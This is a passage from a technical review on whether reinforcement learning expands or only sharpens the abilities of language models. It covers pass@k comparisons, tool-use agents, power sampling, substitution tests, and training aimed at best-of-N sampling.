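Pretraining data also affects how much a model gains from later training. Direct reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to the pretraining data made the gain much larger, but pretraining a model four times the size on the original data did not. These results fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly builds on solutions that pretraining has already made possible.

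### Agents that use tools

Multi-step tool use is much rarer in pretraining data than maths or code, so it is a natural place to look for abilities that post-training creates. Oh and colleagues compared 14 pretrained models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, to their released post-trained versions. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Both versions of each model attempted the tasks in BFCL, ACEBench and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a requested product. With the purpose-built harness and up to 128 attempts per task, the pretrained models overtook the post-trained ones in most cases.

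The largest Gemma model shows how this happens on WebShop.

| Result of 128 attempts at a task | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Some attempts succeed | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| No attempt succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training moved some tasks out of the middle row, where the model succeeds on only some attempts, and into the rows where it always succeeds or always fails. The post-trained model solves a quarter of the tasks on every attempt, which the pretrained model did for none, but it fails every attempt on another 44%. Extra attempts help only with tasks in the middle row.

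Larger pretrained models needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions. On WebShop, the largest Gemma 4 model needed only about three, while the smallest still hadn't overtaken its post-trained version by 128. A larger pretrained model probably finds more rare solutions within a few attempts, so post-training can eliminate more of them.

Oh and colleagues summarise each comparison with a number they call the *Sharpening Tax*. They first measure how much a model relies on repeated attempts:

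$$S(K) = \frac{A(K)-\bar{A}}{1-A(1)}$$

Here A(k) is the model's pass@k, and $\bar{A}$ is the average of its scores at every budget from 1 to K − 1. The numerator is A(K) minus that average, and the denominator is the room for improvement after one attempt. S(K) is close to zero if a model solves everything it can on the first try, and larger if it keeps solving more problems on later attempts. The tax is the pretrained model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. It was positive at 128 attempts in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

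A trained model can solve more tasks than its starting checkpoint and still have a positive tax. Suppose K = 2 and the starting checkpoint solves each task 20% of the time. Its pass@2 is 36%, so S(2) is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2. Suppose the trained model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. It scores 50% with one attempt or two, so its S(2) is zero and the tax is 0.2, even though it solves more tasks at both budgets. The tax measures how much less retries help after training, and they can help less because the model has become reliable. So 36 out of 42 isn't a count of crossovers, and pass@128 is still needed to show whether coverage fell.

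One advantage of the tax is that it can be estimated from relatively few attempts. Across the 42 combinations, the tax at 8 attempts on half of the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the tax at 32 attempts on the other half.

### Why the two agent studies can both be right

Zhai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about agents. On questions that need two searches in sequence, their starting checkpoint scored 36.3% with one attempt and the trained agent scored 33.5%. The trained agent caught up at about four attempts, and by 64 it had solved 81 questions to the checkpoint's 77. On questions that need two independent searches, the trained agent solved 86 and the starting checkpoint 82. On maths problems without search, which weren't part of the training, both solved 84.

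The lead on sequential searches could easily be chance, as an earlier section showed. Across both kinds of search question, the trained agent gained ten questions and lost two. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a real gain, but it comes from one training run, and combining the two groups was decided after seeing the results.

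The studies can disagree partly because they measured different stages of training. Oh and colleagues compared pretrained models with fully post-trained ones. Zhai's team began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general post-training, and added reinforcement learning on 200 questions. If the general post-training had reduced coverage, their starting checkpoint already included that loss, so it couldn't appear in their comparison.

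But this can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, and it lost coverage. Besides Sokoban, they used FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes. On FrozenLake, PPO raised the one-attempt score from 26.3% to 63.7% but lowered the 128-attempt score from 89.1% to 74.1%.

PPO raised pass@1, the success rate on single attempts, by 37 points on FrozenLake and 26 on Sokoban, while Zhai's training slightly lowered it on the two-step questions. Zhai's search agent stayed about as varied as it was before training, so it lost little coverage. Zhai and colleagues trained it with a KL penalty and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the policy could sharpen. The result is an odd success for reinforcement learning, because the reward was for getting a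 single attempt right, and single attempts didn't improve on these questions.

The tasks differ too. In the search experiment, the agent has to combine facts from retrieved paragraphs, and the starting checkpoint could already find them. Both agents stopped benefiting from additional searches after about two, so training didn't teach longer chains of search. Zhai and colleagues say that training reweighted strategies the starting checkpoint already had. Their "expansion" therefore seems to mean that some rare successes became common enough to appear within 64 attempts. Oh's team would probably call this a form of sharpening that happened to do no harm.

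### How the designs shape the results

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Training | Tasks | Largest k | Result at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Pretrained for maths, instruction-tuned for other tasks | RLVR | Maths, code, images | About 1,000 | Starting checkpoint ahead |
| Wu and colleagues, main comparison | Mostly models already tuned to reason | RLVR, including ProRL | Maths, puzzles, facts, code | 16,384 | More questions lost than gained |
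| Oh and colleagues | Pretrained | Full post-training by the developers | Tool use | 128 | Starting checkpoint ahead in most cases |
| Zhai and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | GRPO on 200 questions | Search | 64 | Trained model slightly ahead |
| Bansal and colleagues | Pretraining checkpoints | GRPO | Maths | 32 | Trained model ahead |
| Cai and colleagues | Mixed | GRPO with a teacher's solutions | Maths | 256 | Trained model ahead |

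The two studies that report overall expansion from reinforcement learning alone used the fewest attempts per problem, and many crossovers occur only with more attempts. Yang's best estimates for two maths models put the crossover between 11 and about 60 attempts, so a study that stopped at 32 could have missed it. The small number of attempts explains the search result less well, because the trained agent's lead was still growing at 64.

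Comparing released pairs of models shows what developers' full recipes do to models people use. But developers rarely disclose the data, and the recipes mix fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, so a drop in coverage between two Gemma models can't be attributed to any one of these. Purpose-built training runs make the cause much clearer, but they use small models and short training. None of the models in these comparisons has more than 35 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether the much heavier reinforcement learning at the largest companies goes beyond sharpening.

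Another difference is thinking mode. Most of the trained maths models reason at length in every answer, but Oh's main comparison turned thinking off for the post-trained agents, so it tested them without one of the main skills that post-training gives them. The crossover remained when thinking was turned back on for two large models, but the other twelve pairs were not tested that way.

The result also depends on how answers are marked. When Wen's team checked the reasoning as well as the answer, one trained model kept its lead on AIME at large k. Lucky guesses are less of a problem on agent benchmarks, because the agent has to take the right actions, not just state the right answer.

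### No expansion at this budget

Whether training seems to sharpen a model's existing abilities or expand them can depend entirely on the number of attempts per problem. Two hypothetical problems illustrate this. Training greatly improves the success rate on both.

| | Success rate per attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Solved within 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A, before training | 0.1% | 3% | 98% |
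| Problem A, after training | 20% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Problem B, before training | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| Problem B, after training | 0.1% | 3% | 98% |

With 32 attempts, problem A looks newly solvable and problem B looks unsolvable for both models. With 4,096 attempts, the gain on problem A looks like sharpening and problem B looks newly solvable. Finding no expansion at one budget therefore doesn't rule it out at a larger one, and expansion found at a small budget may disappear with more attempts.

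Zhai and colleagues formally define expansion as solving a problem that the starting checkpoint can't solve at any sampling budget. Taken literally, this definition rules out expansion, since a starting checkpoint with unlimited attempts would eventually solve every problem. Wu and colleagues instead call a problem accessible if the chance of success on one attempt is above a chosen threshold. A test with n attempts can detect success rates of around 1/n or more, so the threshold should be at least about 1/n.

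The evidence that training leaves a model able to solve fewer problems overall is strongest for RLVR on maths with hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. Even there, training usually makes some new problems solvable. Each of the six models in the first table solved between 8 and 48 questions that its starting checkpoint had failed to solve in at least a thousand attempts. Some of these gains may be due to chance, but ProRL's lead at every sampling budget on some puzzles suggests that others are real.

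## Recovering the trained model's performance without training

High coverage is little use to someone who needs a single answer and has no way to check candidates. A stricter test than comparing pass@k is a *substitution test*, in which a better way of sampling from the starting checkpoint takes the place of training. If this method can produce a single answer as accurate as the trained model's, the gain in accuracy did not require new weights.

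Zhang and colleagues express the result as a *recovery rate*, the share of the trained model's gain that the substitute achieves:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{sub}} - A_0(1)}{A_1(1) - A_0(1)}$$

where $A_{\text{sub}}$ is the substitute's accuracy. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and better sampling raises it to 70%, the recovery rate is 80%.

A high recovery rate shows that the starting model could already produce the right answers. It doesn't show that training changed the model in the same way as extra sampling, because two methods can reach the same score for different reasons. The methods also differ in compute, since extra sampling must be repeated for every question. A low recovery rate is inconclusive, because another way of sampling might succeed. For example, pooling answers from several temperatures matched a trained model's coverage when sampling more answers at one temperature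 had not.

### The power distribution

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's likely answers likelier, a sampler might do the same directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed *power sampling*, which aims to draw whole answers from the distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^\alpha, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting checkpoint's probability of answer y. With α = 4, the setting they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

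Lowering the temperature to 1/α applies the same power to each token separately, which gives a different result. Suppose a model writes answers of two tokens, each a or b. The probabilities below adapt an example from Karan and Du, rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Answer | Starting checkpoint | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
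| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |

The first token is b 56% of the time, but that probability is split between two answers, and the most likely complete answer is ab. Lowering the temperature makes b an even more common first token, so ab becomes rarer. Power sampling instead samples complete answers in proportion to their squared probabilities, which makes ab more common.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, calculated the exact difference. Compared with lowering the temperature, power sampling multiplies the odds of token a over token b by

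$$e^{(\alpha-1)(H_b-H_a)}$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Rényi entropies of order α of the text that could follow each token, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. In the example, only one continuation can follow a, so $H_a$ is 0, while two equally likely ones can follow b, so $H_b$ is log 2. The odds of a are therefore twice as high. Power sampling favours tokens that lead to more predictable continuations, and a rule that looks only at the next token's probabilities can't do this.

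This helps when predictable continuations tend to be right. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which they do. A model guesses in 60% of its attempts, and 55% of those guesses are right. In the other 40% it plans first and is right 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling therefore gives the right answer 71% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises this only to 74%, because the model guesses even more often, while power sampling with α = 4 raises it to 86%.

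### Sampling by rewriting

Drawing directly from the power distribution would require adding up $\pi_0(y)^\alpha$ over every possible answer, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du instead used the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, which only has to compare two drafts at a time. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
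3. The software keeps either the new draft or the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely the starting checkpoint was to write each.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

If q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing draft y′ as a replacement for y, the software accepts the new draft with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_0(y')^\alpha\, q(y\mid y')}{\pi_0(y)^\alpha\, q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

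If the model writes its new drafts at temperature 1, the acceptance probability simplifies to the ratio of the new draft's probability to the current draft's, raised to the power α − 1 and capped at 1. With α = 4, the software always accepts a likelier draft, and accepts one that is half as likely an eighth of the time. Karan and Du had the model write drafts at a temperature of 0.25, and the full formula corrects for this.

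With enough rewrites, the results follow the power distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The procedure uses only the starting checkpoint's probabilities, with no answer key, reward model or vote.

### Power sampling against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, using models trained on the MATH dataset. They tested single answers to MATH-500 and to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

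| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
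| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% and 86% of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models, but lowering the temperature recovered 67% and 54% without extra computation. Much of GRPO's apparent benefit was therefore a reduction in randomness that any user could have made. Power sampling's rewriting added only six to eight points to the lower-temperature scores.

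On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO with all three models, but GRPO had trained them only on maths, not code. The lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also only about six problems. The very large lead for Phi is even less informative, because GRPO worked poorly on that model. It barely improved Phi's maths and lowered its HumanEval score below the starting checkpoint's.

The baselines may also contain an error. With ordinary sampling, the two Qwen checkpoints have identical scores on HumanEval (32.9%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (27.8%), which would be a surprising coincidence for two different models. The MATH-500 results don't depend on those figures.

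For an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and M rewrites per block, power sampling generates about MT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, where the average answer was 679 tokens long, this factor was 8.84 with M = 10 and B = 192. The factor grows with the length of the answer, so with the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens.

Karan and Du found that power sampling matched the starting checkpoint's coverage (pass@k) on MATH-500 at large k, while GRPO's levelled off lower. But 16 power-sampled answers use about as many tokens as 141 ordinary ones, so comparing the methods at equal k gives power sampling a much larger token budget.

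### A faster version, before and after training

Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with looking ahead. At each step, their method takes the eight most likely candidates and has the model write eight continuations of each. It then favours the candidates whose continuations have the highest probability under the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, their method took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5 and scored 75.8%, about the same as the original method.

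Majority voting, a much simpler method, did even better on this test. A vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9%, slightly above GRPO's 78.5%, so voting recovered the whole gain from training. But it needs short final answers that software can compare, while power sampling also works on open-ended prompts.

Ji and colleagues also applied the faster version of power sampling to a model already trained with GRPO, which lets us check whether the gains from training and power sampling overlap.

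| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Before GRPO | Gain from power sampling | After GRPO | Gain from power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.2% | +10.2 | 49.2% | +1.0 |
| HumanEval | 41.5% | +7.2 | 52.4% | +2.5 |
| GPQA | 33.3% | +3.1 | 33.3% | +3.1 |

On MATH-500, power sampling raised the GRPO model's score by 9.2 points less than it raised the base model's (an interaction of −9.2 points), as one would expect if GRPO had already produced most of the improvement that power sampling gives. On GPQA, where GRPO hadn't changed the score, power sampling helped both models equally. This pattern supports the idea that the two methods partly do the same job, but a gain of 3.1 points on GPQA is only about six questions.

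### Choosing the answer the model finds likeliest

Best-of-N is a simpler way to find likely answers if it selects the complete answer with the highest log-probability under the starting checkpoint. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 answers per problem, using seven models and six tasks, and found that it often beat greedy decoding.

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to computation. Finding a model's most likely complete answer can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Sampling many answers and scoring them can therefore find answers to which the model already assigned high probability. Fine-tuning models on the selected answers also improved performance, so even a gain that involves new weights may not require information from outside the model.

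Picking the answer with the highest log-probability from N samples stops improving accuracy once N is large enough. The method then returns the model's likeliest text every time, so its accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that text is right. If a smaller N scores above that level, accuracy falls as N grows. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the best of 32 answers by log-probability did slightly worse than one low-temperature answer. It scored 68.4% against 69.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 28.2% against 30.3% on GPQA with Qwen2.5-7B.

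### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power samplers are doing this kind of selection. They found that the samplers don't get close to the power distribution at practical budgets. As α increased, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler began accepting new drafts almost entirely because they were more likely, and then got stuck.

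They also examined Power-SMC, a faster sampler that keeps a population of partial answers and repeatedly replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the others. In one run with 64 partial answers, nearly all the weight fell on about eight of them within 64 tokens. Changing α hardly affected how likely the sampler's answers were, though it should have had a large effect.

Talwar and colleagues then compared Power-SMC with plain selection, which every 64 tokens keeps the four most likely of 16 partial answers and copies them. They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution, to see whether doing so would help.

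| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Plain selection | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned to match the power distribution | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward. Substituting this reward into the formula for ideal RLHF gives $\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\lambda}$, the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/λ. A KL penalty of λ = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. The fine-tuned model is an ordinary model with known probabilities, so Talwar and colleagues could track its progress towards the power distribution during training.

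Fine-tuning worked best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it also raised GPQA accuracy to 41.0%, compared with 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. On Phi, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH-500 and no better than low-temperature sampling on GPQA. The pretrained Qwen model collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the power distribution favours short texts. The samplers had avoided this problem only because they never reached that distribution.

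The evidence against the power distribution is inconclusive. It comes from three models, with answers limited to 1,564 tokens, and several of the differences are only a point or two on 500 problems. Tomihari and Sato report better results from fine-tuning a model on power-sampled answers. The fine-tuned model matched or exceeded power sampling while using much less compute per question. The two results may be compatible, because a model trained to imitate a sampler's output learns the sampler's actual behavior, including its failure to reach the power distribution.

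If Talwar and colleagues are right, reaching the power distribution does not explain the gains, but the accuracy that Karan and Du recovered still came from the starting weights. Power sampling also has a different objective from RLVR, since it favors likely answers rather than correct ones. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a problem, the right one with probability 30% and a wrong one with probability 70%. Power sampling with α = 4 cuts the chance of the right answer to 3%. The ideal RLVR policy with λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^2$, which raises its chance to 76%.

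### Searching over many ways of decoding

Sun and colleagues had found that the trained model's lead under identical decoding settings often disappeared by 16 attempts. They also ran the substitution test with a wide range of decoding methods, including tree search, beam search and resampling. They varied the method and the number of answers only for the starting checkpoint. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model's pass@k fell within the range the starting checkpoint could reach at every budget from 1 to 16.

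With so many combinations to try, some will match by luck. Sun and colleagues found several matches within three points of each target, so they looked for one rule that could predict them. They fitted

$$N_0 \approx a N_1^{\beta}$$

where $N_1$ is the trained model's number of answers and $N_0$ is the number that the starting checkpoint needs to match it. They set β at 0.6 for MATH-500, so each time the trained model's budget doubles, the starting checkpoint needs only about 1.5 times as many answers as before. They used β = 1 for GPQA and for an instruction-following test, and 0 for AIME.

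With one decoding method selected for each benchmark, the rule's predictions differed from the trained model's scores by 3.41 points on average. A baseline that used greedy decoding from the starting checkpoint was off by 3.70 points, which is statistically indistinguishable. Extending the budgets to 64 answers, and to 256 on AIME, raised the rule's average error to 5.02 points. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the starting checkpoint can reach similar scores than to this formula.

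The matches are also matches in pass@k, so without a checker the trained model keeps an advantage that this kind of recovery doesn't remove.

### A few decisions the starting checkpoint doesn't make

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently improve scores. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling, but greedy decoding scored 13.3%. On the 2024 problems it did no better than standard sampling. Power sampling also made endless repetition about twice as common, perhaps because repetitive text is highly predictable.

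In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three pairs of models on MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training, far less than in Karan and Du's experiments. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues sampled the starting checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already included some of the benefit of lower randomness. With low-temperature sampling as the baseline, the recovery rates for Karan and Du's two Qwen models also fall, to 61% and 70%. The rest of the difference may come from the models and the training.

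Favouring likely text failed on AIME because it didn't make right answers more common, even though the starting checkpoint could produce them. With 256 attempts, the starting checkpoint solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

To find where the starting checkpoint and the trained model differed, Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same text at every step and compared their most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, the starting checkpoint sampled the next token as usual. If they didn't, which happened at about 4% of positions, the software inserted the trained model's token.

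| Method, 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.0% | |
| Starting checkpoint, first word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with its own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. This hybrid isn't a substitute for training, because it uses the trained model at every step and runs two models to write one answer. Its answers average about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% taken from the trained model comes to roughly 250 tokens per answer. Each of these tokens changes the text that both models continue from, so a small share of tokens can redirect a whole solution.

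Only the opening word is a substitution made without training, and even that was found by studying the trained model, which starts its answers with "Alright". The estimate is also uncertain, because opening with "Alright, I" instead gave 11.6%, a recovery rate of 17%, and the starting checkpoint's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

Obvious ways of imitating the trained model's style failed. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing "Wait" into the starting checkpoint's answers at fixed kinds of position cut pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of successful hybrid answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were openings or pauses. The benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token for the context, which a fixed rule can't do.

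The hybrid also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than the trained model (95% interval: 0.8 to 11.0 points). Its lead over the starting checkpoint was similar, but the interval for that lead included zero. Mixing complete answers from the two models, in proportions chosen to match the hybrid's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. So the trained model's useful choices can be at least partly separated from its loss of variety.

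### Whether the starting checkpoint would have written the trained model's answers

Yue and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by measuring how predictable the trained model's answers are to the starting checkpoint. They used *perplexity*, which for an answer of T tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and the text before token t. A perplexity of 1.1 means that the starting checkpoint gives each token a probability of about 91%, taking the geometric mean. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities like the lowest among the starting checkpoint's own answers. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the starting checkpoint was already likely to produce such answers.

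Two problems are a very small sample, but a similar pattern appears on the larger MATH-500 benchmark. Karan and Du measured the average log-probability per token that Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigns to answers on this benchmark. The GRPO-trained model's answers were concentrated among those with the highest averages.

Both measurements average over tokens, which hides how unlikely a complete answer can be. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is $\text{PPL}^{-T}$, so a 600-token answer with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of about $10^{-25}$. The solution isn't necessarily that rare, because the model could express the same reasoning in a vast number of ways. Still, low perplexity sets no useful lower limit on the chance of getting a particular answer or of finding a solution at all.

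Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can also hide one decisive step. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives every token of a 600-token answer a probability of 95%, for a perplexity of 1.053. If it would instead choose one of those tokens only once in 10,000 attempts, the perplexity rises only to 1.069. The answer is then 9,500 times less likely, but the change in perplexity would look like ordinary variation between answers. Training that made this choice common would greatly improve accuracy, and the trained model's answers would still have low perplexity under the starting checkpoint.

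A more informative check would give the starting checkpoint the trained model's text up to a suspected decisive step, sample many continuations, and count how many take that step in any wording. The positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differ are natural places to look first.

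## Training designed for repeated sampling, and what it costs

The comparisons so far treat training and sampling as separate changes, even where their effects overlap. Some developers deliberately combine them, either by training a model to give in one draw what used to be its best answer of several, or by training it for a system that will keep drawing several answers. The four scores are still measurable in both cases, but no split of the total gain will show how much each change produced.

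### Moving the samples into training

BOND, the method by Sessa and colleagues, trains a model so that a single answer has the score distribution of best-of-N. Ordinary RLHF can do the same with a different reward. Let u be an answer's rank among the starting checkpoint's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and use log u as the reward. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy is

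$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(\log u)/\lambda} = \pi_0(y)\,u^{1/\lambda}$$

Best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$, where u is the answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two policies are identical when N = 1 + 1/λ. For example, a penalty of λ = 1/3 gives best-of-4. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out this connection in *InfAlign*. To estimate the ranks, they draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the starting checkpoint.

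In the earlier right-or-wrong example, training a model to reproduce best-of-4 raised its one-answer success rate from 10% to 34%. Before training, drawing four answers with a perfect checker would have added the same 24 points. The developer still drew extra samples, but spent the compute on them once, during training. The composition test can detect this, but it can't divide the 24 points between training and sampling.

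### Rewarding only the best of four answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so it evaluates each answer by its own score. If a system will return the best of four answers, only the highest of the four scores matters.

Tang and colleagues worked out how training for repeated sampling changes the training update. They credit each answer with the amount by which it raises the group's best score. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last receives a credit of 0.3 and the others receive zero.

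| Answer's score | Credit in ordinary training (score minus group average) | Credit when only the best counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.30 |

Removing any of the lower three leaves the best score at 0.9, so those answers get no credit. Removing the top answer lowers the best score to 0.6, so it gets a credit of 0.3. The update makes that answer more likely and has no direct effect on the others.

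When answers are either right or wrong, a right answer earns credit only if the other three in its group of four are wrong. For a problem with success rate p, this happens in $4p(1-p)^3$ of groups, which is 42% at p = 25%, 4% at p = 1% and 0.4% at p = 90%. Training therefore nearly stops on problems the model already solves reliably, whereas ordinary training would keep pushing their success rates towards 100%.

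Because so few answers earn credit, the updates are noisy. Subtracting the group's average credit from each of the four answers' credit should reduce the noise, but Tang and colleagues show that it also changes the training goal to optimising the best of three answers. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with groups of four, the versions with and without this subtraction both had only a slight advantage over ordinary training.

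### Fitting the model to its selector

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B to do well on MATH when a reward model picks one of 32 sampled answers. They used the same reward model to pick answers in training and testing.

| | 1 answer | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 22% | 26.8% |
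| Trained for best-of-32 | 26% | 30.8% |

Training raised this model's accuracy by about 4 points both with one answer and with the best of 32, so the interaction between training and sampling was close to zero. One answer from the trained model was nearly as accurate as the best of 32 from the starting checkpoint, even though the training targeted accuracy after selection.

The gain depended on the method used to select an answer. The training did not significantly improve pass@N, so the model mostly became better at producing sets of answers from which this reward model picked correctly. Chow and colleagues trained another version using the answer key to select answers. That version raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0% but gained much less than the first when the reward model picked the answer.

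For code, they trained models on one set of programming problems with groups of eight and tested them on HumanEval. The best version raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, a gain of about nine of the 164 problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

InfAlign applies the same idea to open-ended answers. It aims for the best of four answers from the trained model to beat the best of four from the starting checkpoint. Balashankar and colleagues convert each answer's score to a rank u between 0 and 1, then use $e^{10u}$ as the reward in ordinary RLHF. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top then counts about 55 times as much as moving one from the 50th percentile to the 60th. If the reward were u itself, the two would count equally.

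They also show that u is the best possible reward for the win rate of a single answer at a given KL divergence. Training for best-of-4 must therefore give a lower single-answer win rate than training with u, unless the model moves further from the starting checkpoint. The size of this difference can be calculated from their formulas for ideal policies. The figures below are for a KL divergence of 0.44 nats, with both models drawing the same number of answers.

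| Reward used in training | Win rate, 1 answer each | Win rate, best of 4 each |
|---|---|---|
| u | 76% | 79% |
| $e^{10u}$ | 70% | 86% |

In experiments with a PaLM 2 model at N = 4, InfAlign's win rates after sampling were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summaries. A version trained to improve its worst answer did up to 5% better when an attacker picked the most harmful of several answers. These comparisons are with other trained models, so they don't measure the gain over the starting checkpoint. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. For the single-answer comparison, Balashankar and colleagues used u as the reward, so that result doesn't show what the best-of-4 version gave up on single answers.

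### Choosing how much to sharpen

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, treat the sampling budget as a training setting that controls sharpening. For right-or-wrong answers, they prove that training for pass@k with a KL penalty has the same ideal policy as ordinary one-answer training in which a right answer earns

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

instead of 1, where $p^*$ is the problem's success rate under that ideal policy. With k = 4, a right answer earns more than 1 if $p^*$ is below 37%, and only 0.004 if $p^*$ is 90%.

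A test of two problems, with λ set to 0.1, illustrates the effect. The starting checkpoint solves problem A once in 30 attempts and problem B once in a million. Solving the equation for $p^*$ gives these results.

| | Trained for 1 answer | Trained for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 99.9% | 55% |
| Success rate on B | 2.2% | 31% |
| Average pass@1 | 51% | 43% |
| Average pass@4 | 54% | 87% |

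Once problem A reaches 55%, four attempts already solve it 96% of the time, so training for pass@4 gains little from raising that rate further and shifts toward problem B. This is the ideal result. In a real training run, the model would almost never produce a right answer to problem B, so there would be almost nothing to reinforce.

Matrenok and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on MATH with k set to 1, 2 or 4, then tested them with a range of sampling budgets on AIME 2026, a competition held after both models came out. Models trained with k above 1 usually gained less at one attempt than the k = 1 models, but overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Results on hard programming problems were similar. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so results on a few of them can change where the crossover falls. Still, the experiments suggest that a crossover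 depends partly on the developer's choice of k, since the same checkpoint and training problems can produce a model that is better with one attempt or one that is better with many.

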